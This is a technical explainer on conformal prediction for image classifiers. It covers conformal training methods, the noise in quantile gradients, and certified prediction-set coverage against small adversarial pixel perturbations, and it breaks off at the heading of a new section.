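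The sets are usually far too large. With cross-entropy as the score, a threshold of 5 includes every label with a probability above about 0.0067, so a set can contain as many as 148 labels. If the scores followed an exponential distribution with mean 0.5, a threshold of 1.15 would give 90% coverage, and no set could contain more than three labels. Markov's inequality is nearly exact only when about 90% of the scores are zero and the rest are just above the threshold. With one minus the probability as the score, no score exceeds 1, so a threshold of 5 includes every label.

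Other averages give tighter thresholds. CVaR with β = 0.1 is never below the 90% quantile, so it is a valid threshold. The mean plus three standard deviations is also valid, by Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's.

| Threshold that guarantees 90% coverage | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| The 90% quantile | 3 | 1 |
| CVaR, the mean of the worst 10% | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 3.70 | 9.04 |
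| Ten times the mean (Markov) | 30.5 | 17.2 |

Minimising CVaR or the variance-penalised mean lowers an upper bound on the interval width. The bound is close to the true width for C but eight or nine times too high for D, so an optimiser that minimises the bound will not select D.

All of these bounds concern average loss on new data, and the training loss can be far lower, as it is for the memorising model. Duchi and Namkoong show that, with probability at least 1 − C₁·exp(−ρ), the expected loss of their robust solution on new data is at most its worst-case training loss plus C₂ρ/n, where C₁ and C₂ depend on the loss and the range of models. By Markov's inequality, dividing that bound by α gives a threshold for the distribution that produced the training data, computed from those data alone. But a few hundred fresh examples are enough to estimate the quantile directly and get a much smaller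 threshold, so the Markov threshold is useful in practice mainly for distributions from which no calibration sample exists.

### Why these objectives are hard to optimise

Neural networks learn from small random batches of examples. If the objective is a plain average over the data, the gradient on a random batch is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible batches equals the gradient on the full data set. Batch gradients of worst-case terms and quantiles are biased.

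Small batches underestimate CVaR on average. Model D's true value is 8.2, but batches of ten, with the largest error in each used as the mean of the worst tenth, give an average estimate of 6.1. Only about 57% of these batches contain an error of 10, and the rest give an estimate of 1. Batches of 100 raise the average to 7.9. The formula with τ removes the bias, because for any fixed τ it is a plain average, and the optimiser can adjust τ together with the model. The estimates are still noisy, because with β = 0.1 and a batch of 32, only about three examples contribute to the model's gradient, each with ten times its usual weight.

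Variance penalties have a similar problem. The variance contains the square of the mean loss, and the gradient of a square is a product of two averages, the mean loss and its gradient. Using one sampled example for both factors gives a biased result, so an unbiased estimate needs at least two. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization for Non-convex Inf-Projection Problems*, avoid the product by adding one extra variable. For a mean loss m that is not negative,

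−½m² = min over y ≥ 0 of ( ½y² − y·m )

For fixed y, the right side is linear in m, so a single sampled loss is enough. But the problem may become non-convex even when the loss is convex, and the theory guarantees only a nearly stationary point, where the slope is close to zero. For this penalty, reaching a tolerance of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps.

The DRO form stores one weight per training example, and updating all n weights at every step is impractical for large data sets. A tree structure reduces the work per step to the order of log n, but Yan and colleagues point out that noise in the weights' gradient can multiply the number of steps by up to n. They compared the two approaches on four data sets with between 32,561 and about 2.4 million examples. Their method reached similar or lower training and test errors, and was much faster on the three larger sets.

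Some worst-case objectives require handling the maximum directly. In *Optimal Epoch Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Methods for Min-Max Optimization*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2020) analyse an algorithm for such objectives that takes a descent step for the model and an ascent step for the adversary on each sample. It runs in epochs, each starting from the average of the previous one, with half the step sizes and twice as many steps. When the objective is strongly convex in the model and strongly concave in the adversary (curved at least as much as a fixed quadratic in each direction), the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε steps to bring the duality gap below ε. This gap measures how much the two sides together could still gain by changing their choices. The earlier general result was 1/ε², which meant that a tenfold gain in accuracy took a hundred times as many steps, rather than ten.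 Yan and colleagues note that the new rate matches the lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on it without further assumptions.

A deep network's loss is not convex, so the relevant result is the weaker one for objectives that become strongly convex after adding a quadratic term. This result also concerns reaching a nearly stationary point, which takes about 1/ε⁴ steps, down from 1/ε⁶. Both results require the objective to be strongly concave in the adversary's variables. In DRO those variables are the example weights, and the objective is linear in them, so the designer has to add a penalty for moving the weights instead of relying on a hard limit alone.

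Minimising over an extra free variable works for CVaR and for the variance, but not for set size. If q were free, the optimiser would lower it until every set was empty. It has to remain the quantile of the current model's scores, which is found by minimising a different function. Shi and colleagues therefore nest one minimisation inside the other. Earlier methods estimate q from each batch, which introduces error, and *Conformal Risk Minimization with Variance Reduction* attributes unstable training to the gradient estimates of one such method.

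### Set size for a model that is already trained

Yan's group has also analysed the thresholds that determine set size, but for models that are already trained. In *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023) consider perturbed inputs. An earlier method by Gendler and colleagues guards against every perturbation within a given radius by raising the threshold by the most that any such perturbation can increase the score. Raising a threshold of 0.7 by 0.2, for example, lowers the probability a label needs to enter the set from 0.3 to 0.1, so the largest possible set grows from three labels to ten. The method applies the same high threshold to clean, easy inputs.

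Ghosh and colleagues relax the requirement by asking for coverage under random perturbations instead of worst-case ones. For each calibration example, they draw many perturbations and take a high quantile of the resulting scores, then take a quantile of those values across examples. For a 90% target, the two levels could be 97.8% and 92%, whose product is about 90%. In tests on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this gave smaller prediction sets than the worst-case method, whose coverage far exceeded the target. The weaker guarantee does not protect against an attacker who finds the rare perturbations it leaves out.

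For clean inputs, *Improving Uncertainty Quantification of Deep Classifiers via Neighborhood Conformal Prediction* (Ghosh, Belkhouja and colleagues, 2023) lets the threshold vary with the input. The threshold is a weighted quantile of the scores of the calibration examples nearest to the new input in the network's last hidden layer, with closer examples given more weight. The paper proves that the expected threshold is no higher than the standard one if the network's representation separates the classes well enough and examples with low scores cluster in the well-separated regions. For the result to hold with ten equally common classes, α = 0.1 and at most 5% of each class's data outside its well-separated region, low-scoring examples must be at least 1.17 times as concentrated near a well-separated input as in its class overall.

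A lower average threshold does not necessarily mean smaller sets. Suppose half the inputs are easy, with one label at probability 0.97, and half are hard, with one label at 0.3, one at 0.25 and nine at 0.05. A shared threshold of 0.8 gives one label for easy inputs and two for hard ones. Thresholds of 0.5 for easy inputs and 0.95 for hard ones have a lower average, 0.725, but give one label and eleven. Set sizes therefore have to be measured, in addition to proving the theorem. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, the method cut the mean set size of a ResNet50 network from 13.24 labels to 6.44 with one widely used score and from 2.94 to 2.54 with a better one. Part of the first reduction came from lowering coverage from 93.8% to 90.2%, closer to the 90% target.

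Ghosh and colleagues also tracked a ResNet50 as it trained on CIFAR-100. Over time, images of the same class formed tighter clusters in the hidden layer, and the prediction sets from their method shrank. The training loss contained no term for set size, so the sets shrank as a by-product of ordinary learning.

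## Simulating calibration during training

*Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2021) introduced conformal training, which includes the size of prediction sets in the training loss. Each training step simulates split conformal prediction on the current batch. It computes a threshold from some of the examples, forms prediction sets for the others, and adjusts the network to shrink those sets. After training, the engineer calibrates the network on fresh data as usual, so the usual coverage guarantee holds.

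### One training step

A label is either in a prediction set or outside it, so a tiny change in the network's weights almost never changes the size of a set. The gradient of set size is therefore zero nearly everywhere, which gives the optimiser nothing to follow. Stutz and colleagues replace yes-or-no membership with a number between 0 and 1. For a threshold q and a temperature T, the soft membership of label y is

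c_y(x) = σ( (q − s(x, y)) / T ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The paper's scores are higher for more likely labels, so its formula has the opposite sign. A label exactly at the threshold has a membership of 0.5. In the photograph example, the probabilities are 0.55 for fox squirrel, 0.25 for grey squirrel, 0.12 for marmot and 0.08 for a fourth animal. With one minus the probability as the score and a threshold of 0.85, the ordinary set has two labels. The soft memberships at T = 0.1 are 0.98, 0.73, 0.43 and 0.33, for a soft size of 2.47. At T = 0.01 the soft size is 2.05, closer to the true size of 2, but labels far from the threshold then have almost no gradient.

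A training step proceeds as follows.

1. Split the batch at random into a calibration half and a prediction half.
2. Compute the scores of the true labels in the calibration half, and take their smooth 1 − α quantile as q.
3. Compute the soft membership of every label for each example in the prediction half.
4. Add up the memberships to get each example's soft set size, and compute the loss.
5. Update the weights with the gradient of the loss, which passes through both the scores and q.
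6. Discard q and move on to the next batch.

The smooth quantile in step 2 comes from an approximate sorting routine that blends neighbouring scores, so that q changes gradually as the weights change. The loss is

log( mean over the prediction half of [ L(x, y) + λ·Ω(x) ] ), with Ω(x) = max( 0, Σ_y c_y(x) − κ )

The size penalty Ω counts the labels in the prediction set beyond the first κ, so setting κ to 1 leaves single-label sets unpenalised. L is an optional classification loss, and λ balances it against Ω. In its simplest form, L is 1 − c_y(x), where y is the true label, and it is small when the set contains y.

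Even without L, the optimiser cannot reduce this loss by emptying every set. If an update raised every score by the same amount, q would rise equally and no set would change. The sets shrink only when the scores of wrong labels rise relative to q, which is set by the scores of the true labels. The loss can therefore distinguish classifiers E and F from the previous section, which have the same cross-entropy although E needs two labels and F needs one.

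Stutz and colleagues use minus the logarithm of the probability as the training score. It ranks labels exactly as one minus the probability does, so for a given trained model the two scores give identical sets after final calibration. But training with one minus the probability gave worse results, probably because probabilities near 0 or 1 pass on very little gradient. Results were worse still with the cumulative score, known as APS. It lists the labels from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities down to the candidate, counting a random fraction of the candidate's own. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training with the cumulative score gave sets of 5.79 labels on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1 between training runs, compared with an average of 2.18 labels for the logarithmic score.

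The same method can control which labels appear in the sets. For many classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, giving the class ten times the weight in the size penalty cut its average set size by 20% or more, but made sets slightly larger overall. A designer can also add a penalty for particular wrong labels to L. On CIFAR-100, Stutz and colleagues penalised sets that included natural objects when the true label was a human-made object. The share of such sets fell from 40% to 16%, but the average set grew from 10.4 labels to 16.5.

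### Losses without a calibration step

Anthony Bellotti had published a simpler method a few months earlier. It includes every label whose logit (the network's raw output before conversion to a probability) exceeds 1, and it keeps that threshold throughout training. With a fixed threshold, the network could empty every set by lowering all its logits. Bellotti's loss therefore adds the squared difference between the batch's soft coverage and the target:

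( mean of c_y(x) for the true labels − (1 − α) )²

This leaves out the calibration step, so the network is trained for a threshold that nobody will use. With α = 0.01 and one minus the probability as the final score, Bellotti's method gave larger sets than ordinary training on MNIST (2.70 labels against 2.23) and smaller ones on Fashion-MNIST (1.90 against 2.05).

These comparisons change the score and the loss as well as the threshold. Stutz and colleagues also ran their own method with a fixed threshold, the logarithmic score and the classification loss. Its prediction sets averaged 2.50 labels on MNIST and 2.69 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 2.11 and 1.67 when each training step included calibration. On CIFAR-10, where they retrained only the last layer of the network, the fixed threshold did equally well, at 2.84 labels.

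A 2022 method by Einbinder and colleagues has a different aim, which is accurate coverage for each kind of input. Shi and colleagues, who use it as a baseline for their bilevel method, write its loss as

max over α in [0, 1] of | (1 − α) − q(α) |

where q(α) is the 1 − α quantile of the scores in the batch. The loss is zero when the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The cumulative score has this property whenever the network's probabilities are correct, because the true label then falls in each stretch of the cumulative sum with a probability equal to that stretch's length. An overconfident network gives true labels too little probability too often, so their scores pile up near 1. Einbinder's loss thus penalises false confidence and contains no term for set size. Smaller sets can follow, because a network that is rarely confident and wrong needs a lower threshold.

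### Fifty calibration points

With a batch of 100 and α = 0.01, the calibration half contains 50 scores. The conformal rule then requires the 51st smallest score (⌈51 × 0.99⌉ = 51), but there are only 50. Under the strict rule, every prediction set would contain every label whatever the model's weights, so the size penalty would have no gradient. An error rate of 1% needs at least 99 calibration scores, and therefore a batch of at least 198.

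The code that Stutz and colleagues published doesn't apply the strict rule. Its scores are high for labels that fit well, so it computes a quantile from the lower end, at level α(1 + 1/n) = 0.0102. This is a valid quantile level, and the result is close to the worst of the 50 scores. If higher scores are worse, the corresponding level is 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098. This is above 1, so a programmer has to cap it at 1 and use the largest score.

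Either way, training continues with a threshold that is slightly too low and very noisy. The largest of 50 scores covers 98.0% of new examples on average (50/51) instead of 99%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, because a single odd example can set the threshold. With a batch of 500, the rule selects the 249th smallest of 250 scores, which covers 99.2% on average with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

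On MNIST, training worked with batches of 500 and 1,000. With batches of 100 and no classification loss, it failed to converge at any of three learning rates. The sets contained 7 to 10 of the ten digits, and accuracy was below 25%. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the likely cause was too few calibration scores. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they chose batches of 100 for Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR-100 after comparing several sizes. They also chose 100 for MNIST once the loss included the classification term, which rewards covering the true label even when q is poor.

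One way to avoid the missing rank is to train with a larger α than the one used for final calibration. On MNIST, without further tuning, this reduced accuracy to 40% with α = 0.05 and to 13% with α = 0.1. It worked better on EMNIST, where a network trained at α = 0.01 and calibrated at α = 0.001 gave sets of 13.65 labels on average, compared with 15.73 after ordinary training.

### Smaller sets and lower accuracy

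The table gives average set sizes at α = 0.01 with the classification loss included. Each figure is averaged over ten trained networks and ten random calibration-test splits. Accuracy is the share of examples whose most probable label is correct, reported for the networks tuned to the probability score.

| Dataset | Probability score: ordinary → conformal training | Cumulative score: ordinary → conformal training | Accuracy: ordinary → conformal training |
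|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 classes | 2.23 → 2.11 | 2.50 → 2.14 | 92.4% → 91.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 classes | 2.05 → 1.67 | 2.36 → 1.72 | 89.2% → 89.2% |
| EMNIST, 52 classes | 2.66 → 2.49 | 4.23 → 2.87 | 83.8% → 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 2.93 → 2.84 | 3.30 → 2.93 | 82.6% → 82.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 10.63 → 10.44 | 16.62 → 12.73 | 73.4% → 73.3% |

The EMNIST network produces smaller sets even though its top label is wrong more often. At α = 0.01 the threshold depends on the hardest examples, so training can shrink the sets by moving the true label from 20th place to fifth on a hard image, even if the true label drops out of first place on a few others. This helps users who read the whole set but harms those who act on the top label. On WineQuality, which has only two classes, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 73.9% while the average set barely shrank, from 1.76 labels to 1.74.

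The gains on the two CIFAR datasets were probably small because Stutz and colleagues retrained only the final layer of networks already trained with cross-entropy. Replacing that layer with a small nonlinear network did not help, so they suspect that the features learned with cross-entropy left little room for improvement.

### Noise in the threshold's gradient

A larger batch gives a more accurate threshold, but it barely improves the threshold's gradient, which the optimiser also needs. *Conformal Risk Minimization with Variance Reduction* explains why. The quantile of a batch is the score of the one example at the required rank, or a weighted average of two neighbours. With weights γ and 1 − γ, its gradient is

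γ · ∇S₍ⱼ₎ + (1 − γ) · ∇S₍ⱼ₊₁₎

where S₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest score and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. The variance of this estimate is about γ² + (1 − γ)² times the variance of the gradient among examples at the threshold. The factor lies between ½ and 1 and doesn't contain the batch size. Whether the calibration half has 250 examples or 2,500, one or two of them determine the direction in which the optimiser tries to move q.

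The paper's remedy uses a known identity for the true quantile:

∇q = E[ ∇s(X, Y) | s(X, Y) = q ]

The gradient of the threshold is the average gradient of the score over all examples whose scores equal the threshold. A finite batch has almost no such examples, but it has several with scores close to the threshold. Averaging the gradients of m of these nearby examples divides the variance by roughly m, but introduces a bias that grows as the average includes examples further from the threshold. VR-ConfTr replaces the noisy estimate with one of this kind and leaves the rest of the training step unchanged.

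On Fashion-MNIST, ordinary training gave 85% accuracy and prediction sets averaging 3.2 labels. The original conformal training gave 80% accuracy and sets of 3.0 labels, while the variance-reduced version gave 84% and 2.7. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from noise in the gradient rather than from the aim of making sets smaller. The paper also tested MNIST and datasets of handwritten Japanese characters and abdominal scans, and it reports faster convergence and smaller prediction sets throughout.

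The problem would be worse in regression, to which Stutz and colleagues say their method could extend. With absolute error as the score, the size loss depends only on the threshold. The naive gradient then comes entirely from one or two examples per batch, and the prediction half contributes nothing. Even without this noise, such a loss would select model D from the previous section, which has narrower intervals but larger worst errors, whereas CVaR selects C.

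### Learning the threshold across batches

Shi and colleagues avoid estimating the threshold afresh from each batch. Their method, Direct Prediction Set Minimization (DPSM), treats q as one more number to learn, and carries it from batch to batch. For a score S, the pinball loss is

(1 − α)(S − q) if S ≥ q, and α(q − S) otherwise

and its average over the training examples is smallest when q is their 1 − α quantile. With α = 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, each score above q raises it by 0.009 and each score below lowers it by 0.001. The two effects cancel when nine scores in ten lie below q. The full problem is bilevel, with this minimisation as a constraint:

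min over θ and q of [ cross-entropy + λ · average soft set size at q ], where q minimises the average pinball loss

The algorithm divides the training data into two halves and draws a batch from each at every step. It uses the first batch to compute the cross-entropy gradient and update q, and the second to compute the gradient of the soft set size with q held fixed. This avoids the noise described above because no gradient passes through the threshold. But it leaves out the effect of the weights on q, which is part of the true gradient of the nested problem. With q fixed, the size term pushes every label out of the set, including the true one, and the cross-entropy term has to counteract this for the true label. Shi and colleagues know of no stochastic algorithm with a convergence proof that fits their problem, and they leave finding one to future work. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, the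 learned q was less accurate than the batch quantiles for the first 25 epochs (passes through the data), but it was close to the quantile of the full training set after about 35.

Their theory concerns the gap between the size loss that a method computes in training and the true size loss, which uses the exact quantile of the whole population. For n training examples and batches of size s, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

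- Batch quantiles: the gap is at least of order 1/s and at most of order 1/√s.
- DPSM: the gap is at most of order 1/√n.

Rounding contributes to the 1/s term. With s = 128 and α = 0.1, the rule selects the 117th smallest score, which covers 117/129 of new examples on average, or 90.7% instead of 90%. This excess doesn't average out over many batches because it has the same sign in every batch. The 1/√s term comes from the random scatter of the batch quantile around its mean.

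The comparison between the two bounds requires batches of at most √n examples. CIFAR-100 has 45,000 training images, which allow batches of up to 212, so the batches of 64 or 128 used for it meet this condition. Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) has 4,310 training images, which allow 65, and iNaturalist (here, 341 species of fungi) has 15,345, which allow 123. Shi and colleagues used batches of 128 for both, so the lower bound does not apply to four of their six combinations of dataset and network. The DPSM bound also assumes that q solves the inner problem exactly and that the classifier is fixed in advance. A classifier fitted to the same n examples is not fixed in this sense, which is the same problem that arises when choosing among 100 models. Neither bound applies to coverage on new data.

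The average set sizes at α = 0.1, with one minus the probability as the score, were as follows.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Einbinder's loss | Conformal training | DPSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, DenseNet | 3.50 | 1.62 | 4.10 | 0.90 |
| Caltech-101, ResNet | 1.57 | 1.64 | 1.52 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 2.59 | 2.27 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 3.39 | 3.01 | 3.77 | 2.94 |
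| iNaturalist, DenseNet | 94.58 | 77.13 | 79.93 | 61.22 |
| iNaturalist, ResNet | 99.48 | 73.09 | 76.73 | 70.04 |

All methods reached 90% coverage after calibration. Shi and colleagues report prediction sets 20.46% smaller than those of the best earlier method, averaged over these six cases and six more with the cumulative score. They give no accuracy figures, so the effect on top-1 accuracy is unknown.

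### How much the gains depend on the comparison

A sceptic could object that such percentages depend mostly on the researchers' choice of score and baseline. The published figures support much of this objection.

The choice of score often affects set size more than conformal training does. On CIFAR-100, conformal training cut the average set size under the cumulative score from 16.62 labels to 12.73, or by 23%. Switching the ordinary network to the probability score instead cut it to 10.63, or by 36%. Conformal training under the probability score removed only another 2%. On EMNIST, the ordinary network with the better score also produced smaller sets than the retrained network with the worse score.

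Two of the percentages behind DPSM's average reduction in set size compare DPSM with a method that was not the best earlier one, and a third divides an increase by the wrong base. Correcting these from the printed set sizes changes the average only slightly, to 19.9%. But the reduction varies widely between datasets, averaging 49% on Caltech-101, 10% on iNaturalist and 1% on CIFAR-100. For one CIFAR-100 network with the cumulative score, DPSM's sets were 10% larger than those from Einbinder's loss.

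The average set size of 0.90 on Caltech-101 is the lowest possible at 90% coverage, because a set that contains the true label has at least one member. It also means that at least 10% of the sets are empty. A user who receives an empty set learns that the input is unusual but gets no candidate label. If the system always included the most probable label, the average would be at least 1, which is still well below 1.62. On ResNet, though, at least 0.09 of DPSM's 0.66-label advantage over cross-entropy, or about a seventh, comes from counting empty sets as an improvement.

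Baseline results also vary between papers. Stutz and colleagues found that conformal training with the classification loss beat cross-entropy on all five datasets in their table. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, it gave larger sets than cross-entropy in two of six cases, and larger sets than Einbinder's loss, which has no size term, in five. On Fashion-MNIST, the version without the classification loss reduced set size by 18% and accuracy by 0.3 points in Stutz and colleagues' paper, but reduced them by 6% and five points in *Conformal Risk Minimization with Variance Reduction*. The method is sensitive to tuning, so its results can depend on who tunes it.

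Some gains remain despite this objection. With the probability score, which gave the ordinary networks their smallest sets in Stutz's table, conformal training still reduced set size by 2% to 19%. DPSM had the smallest sets in all six cases with that score. For a well-tuned network, it is reasonable to expect a reduction of a few per cent, and more where ordinary training ranks the labels poorly.

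Smaller sets can also come with less even coverage. Shi and colleagues grouped CIFAR-100 test images by the size of their prediction sets and measured the largest departure from 90% coverage in any group. For DenseNet, this departure was 12 percentage points after cross-entropy training, 17 after DPSM and 21 after conformal training, but only 9 with Einbinder's loss. Coverage by class changed little.

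### Why the final calibration remains

The two halves of a training batch are exchangeable with each other, so the simulated threshold covers roughly the intended share of the prediction half. But after the first epoch the network has trained on both halves, so they are not exchangeable with a new input, and their scores tend to be lower than those of examples it has never seen. A threshold that covers 99% of the training examples will then cover a smaller share of new ones, as happened in the extreme with the memorising model. DPSM's learned q is also a quantile of training scores, so it has the same defect, which better gradients don't fix.

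Stutz and colleagues therefore discard all the training thresholds. They calibrate the MNIST and CIFAR networks on 5,000 held-out images, and Shi and colleagues use 3,000 for CIFAR-100. Calibrating on held-out data after every update would make the simulation more realistic, but it would leave fewer examples for training and add computation. It would also make the network depend on the held-out examples, so the final calibration would still need different ones.

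Tuning needs the same care. For the larger datasets, Stutz and colleagues searched 792 combinations of batch size, learning rate, temperature, size weight and κ. They chose the combination that gave the smallest prediction sets on splits of the same pool of calibration and test images that they later used to report results. This does little harm in a benchmark with thousands of images. A hospital with a few hundred calibration cases would need to make the choice on separate data or adjust for the selection.

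Final calibration restores coverage only for new data that are exchangeable with the calibration data. None of the losses above uses perturbed inputs or data from a second distribution, so training can shrink the prediction sets by relying on image details that an attacker can alter or that a different camera would not record. Robust conformal training adds perturbed inputs to the simulated batch, and conformal risk training replaces set size with a tail risk, but both must also solve the problems of noisy thresholds and reused data.

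## Certified coverage for perturbed inputs

An attacker who alters an input after calibration can push the true label out of the prediction set without changing the model or the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and a network gives the true label of a clean photograph a probability of 0.25. The label's score is one minus that probability, or 0.75, so the set contains the label. If an invisible change to the pixels lowers the probability to 0.1, the score rises to 0.9 and the set no longer contains the label.

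The rank argument fails here because the calibration examples are scored unmodified, while the new example is attacked before it is scored. Its score tends to be higher than theirs, so its rank is no longer uniform. Applying the same attack to the calibration examples would restore exchangeability, but only for that attack, and a defender rarely knows which attack to expect.

How much coverage falls depends on the task and the size of the perturbation. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) used a standard gradient search to attack three image classifiers whose coverage target was 90%. Coverage fell only slightly, to between 87.8% and 89.0%. In a regression task, where a network predicted the total reward of simulated agents from their starting positions, changes of up to 0.04 per input value lowered coverage to 74.5%.

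The image attacks were very small, with a radius of 0.02 or 0.03 in ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a radius of 0.03 can change one colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by about 8 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values by about a seventh of a step each.

### The lowest score nearby

Let x be the clean input, x̃ the input that the system receives, and q the ordinary threshold from clean calibration data. The attacker can choose any x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε. For each label, the defender computes the lowest score within the same distance of the received input:

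s_min(x̃, y) = min over ‖x′ − x̃‖ ≤ ε of s(x′, y)

The robust prediction set contains every label with s_min(x̃, y) ≤ q. The coverage proof is short.

1. The clean input x lies within ε of x̃, so it is one of the points x′ in the minimum.
2. For the true label y, s_min(x̃, y) is therefore at most s(x, y).
3. Whenever the clean score s(x, y) is at or below q, the robust set for x̃ contains y.
4. The clean example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, so its score is at or below q with probability at least 1 − α.

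Step 3 holds for every x̃ the attacker could pick, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model, the threshold and the calibration data. The defender can replace the exact minimum with any lower bound on it and keep the guarantee, although a loose bound makes the prediction sets larger.

Step 1 assumes that distance is the same in both directions. This can fail for data with binary features, as Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) discuss in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*. If the attacker may delete three features and add one, the defender has to search over adding three and deleting one.

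The defender can also do the extra work during calibration. Jeary and colleagues replace each calibration score with the true label's highest score within ε of that input, and compute the threshold from these worst-case scores. These scores are exchangeable with the new example's worst-case score, which is at least as high as the true label's score on the attacked input. New inputs then need only their ordinary scores, but changing ε requires recalibrating.

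Robust sets usually cover more than 90% under any particular attack. If the attacker has already moved the input by ε, the search for the minimum reaches points up to 2ε from the clean image, and the set includes every label that looks acceptable at any point searched.

Finding the exact minimum is usually intractable for a deep network. A gradient search can miss the minimum and overestimate it, which invalidates the proof. The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain a provable bound.

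### Averages over noisy copies

The 2022 method of Gendler and colleagues, randomised smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), needs only the model's outputs. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and averages their scores. However erratic the network is, this average changes slowly, because the noise around two nearby images overlaps heavily. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, moving the input by ε in ℓ2 distance can raise an average score p to at most

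Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ )

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, ε/σ is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.85 rises to 0.94. A label then needs an average probability of only 0.06 to enter the set, instead of 0.15. More noise makes the increase smaller but the images harder to classify.

The bound applies to the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute. RSCP averages over a limited number of noisy copies instead and does not account for the difference. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, point out that this invalidates the guarantee in practice. Bounding the error of every calibration score separately doesn't work well, because if each of 10,000 independent bounds holds with probability 0.999, they all hold with probability about 0.00005.

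Their corrected version, RSCP+, treats the sampled average itself as the score. Each example gets its own independent noise, so the scores of clean examples are still exchangeable and the rank argument applies to them directly. Sampling error then matters only for the new example, once at the clean input and once at the received one. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of N copies errs in the harmful direction by more than

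b = √( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

with probability at most β. RSCP+ includes every label whose sampled average is at most

b + Φ( Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + ε/σ )

where τ is the conformal threshold for a coverage of 1 − α + 2β. The extra 2β makes up for the two possible errors.

This correction can enlarge the prediction set until it contains every label. With N = 256 and β = 0.001, b is 0.116. If τ is 0.85 and ε/σ is 0.5, the limit is 1.106, and every label is included because no score can exceed 1. At the same N, β and ε/σ, this happens whenever τ is above about 0.64. To avoid it, the network would have to give the true label an average probability of at least 0.36 across the noisy copies, for about 90% of the calibration images.

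Ge Yan and colleagues found this failure in their baseline, which combined the correction with RSCP's original scores. The average set contained all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

### What the post-training transformation changes

To get useful sets, Ge Yan and colleagues rescale the score before averaging, without retraining the network. Their post-training transformation first replaces each score with its rank among the scores of 500 additional labelled examples, scaled to between 0 and 1. It then applies a steep sigmoid centred on 0.9, which turns a rank of 0.89 into 0.02 and a rank of 0.91 into 0.98, so most results are close to 0 or 1.

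The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so it would not change ordinary conformal sets, but it can change RSCP's sets because it is applied before the averaging. When RSCP raises its threshold, the excess coverage is roughly the increase times the density of scores at the threshold. The transformation spreads out the scores there, so the same increase includes fewer of them.

With one minus the probability as the base score, the average prediction set fell from 10 labels to 2.29 on CIFAR-10 and from 100 to 26.1 on CIFAR-100, both at ε = 0.125. On ImageNet, at ε = 0.25, it stayed at 1,000. It fell to 59.1 only when Ge Yan and colleagues also replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a bound that uses the observed variance of the copies. The 16.9-fold improvement they report is 1,000 divided by 59.1, so it depends on the number of classes in the benchmark. They also propose a robust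 form of conformal training, which shrinks the CIFAR-100 sets further.

More noisy copies help, but slowly. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number from 256 to 4,096 reduced the average set from 2.29 labels to 1.82.

The transformation worked much less well in the experiments of Jeary and colleagues. Their prediction sets on CIFAR-10 contained 8.36 labels on average, with the same ε/σ of 0.5, four times as many copies and a radius of only 0.03. The sets were reasonably small in some random splits of the data and contained every label in others, depending on which 500 examples set the ranks. Ge Yan and colleagues probably did better partly because they used a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images, whereas Jeary and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary images with random crops and flips.

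### Counting copies instead of averaging scores

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski replace the near-yes-or-no score with an exact one. Their method, BinCP, fixes a share, such as 60%, and finds for each calibration example the score that 60% of its noisy copies stay at or below. The conformal quantile of these values becomes the cut-off. For clean inputs, the prediction set contains every label that scores at or below the cut-off on at least 60% of the copies. To allow for an attacker, the required share falls to

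Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.6) − ε/σ )

which is about 40% when ε/σ is 0.5.

This number depends only on the original share and on ε/σ, so a single calculation covers every image and every network. The strongest earlier smoothing method, CAS, needs at least one such calculation for each calibration or test point. BinCP also works with unbounded scores such as logits, which RSCP and CAS cannot use.

Counting also makes the sampling correction smaller, because a count of independent yes-or-no outcomes has a known binomial distribution. If a label passes on all 150 copies, the binomial calculation gives a lower bound of 95.5% on its exact share at 99.9% confidence, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives only 84.8%. The advantage is greatest for labels that pass on nearly all copies or almost none.

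On CIFAR-10, BinCP produced small sets with about 150 copies per image, while CAS's sets grew considerably with fewer than 2,000 copies. On ImageNet with 2,000 copies, CAS returned all 1,000 labels at 90% coverage, so Zargarbashi and Bojchevski compared the methods at 85%, where BinCP's sets were smaller. They acknowledge that running a network 150 times for one prediction is still a lot of computation. For attacks measured by the sum of absolute pixel changes (ℓ1 distance), a different kind of noise allows an exact calculation, which removes the sampling error.

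### Bounds from inside the network

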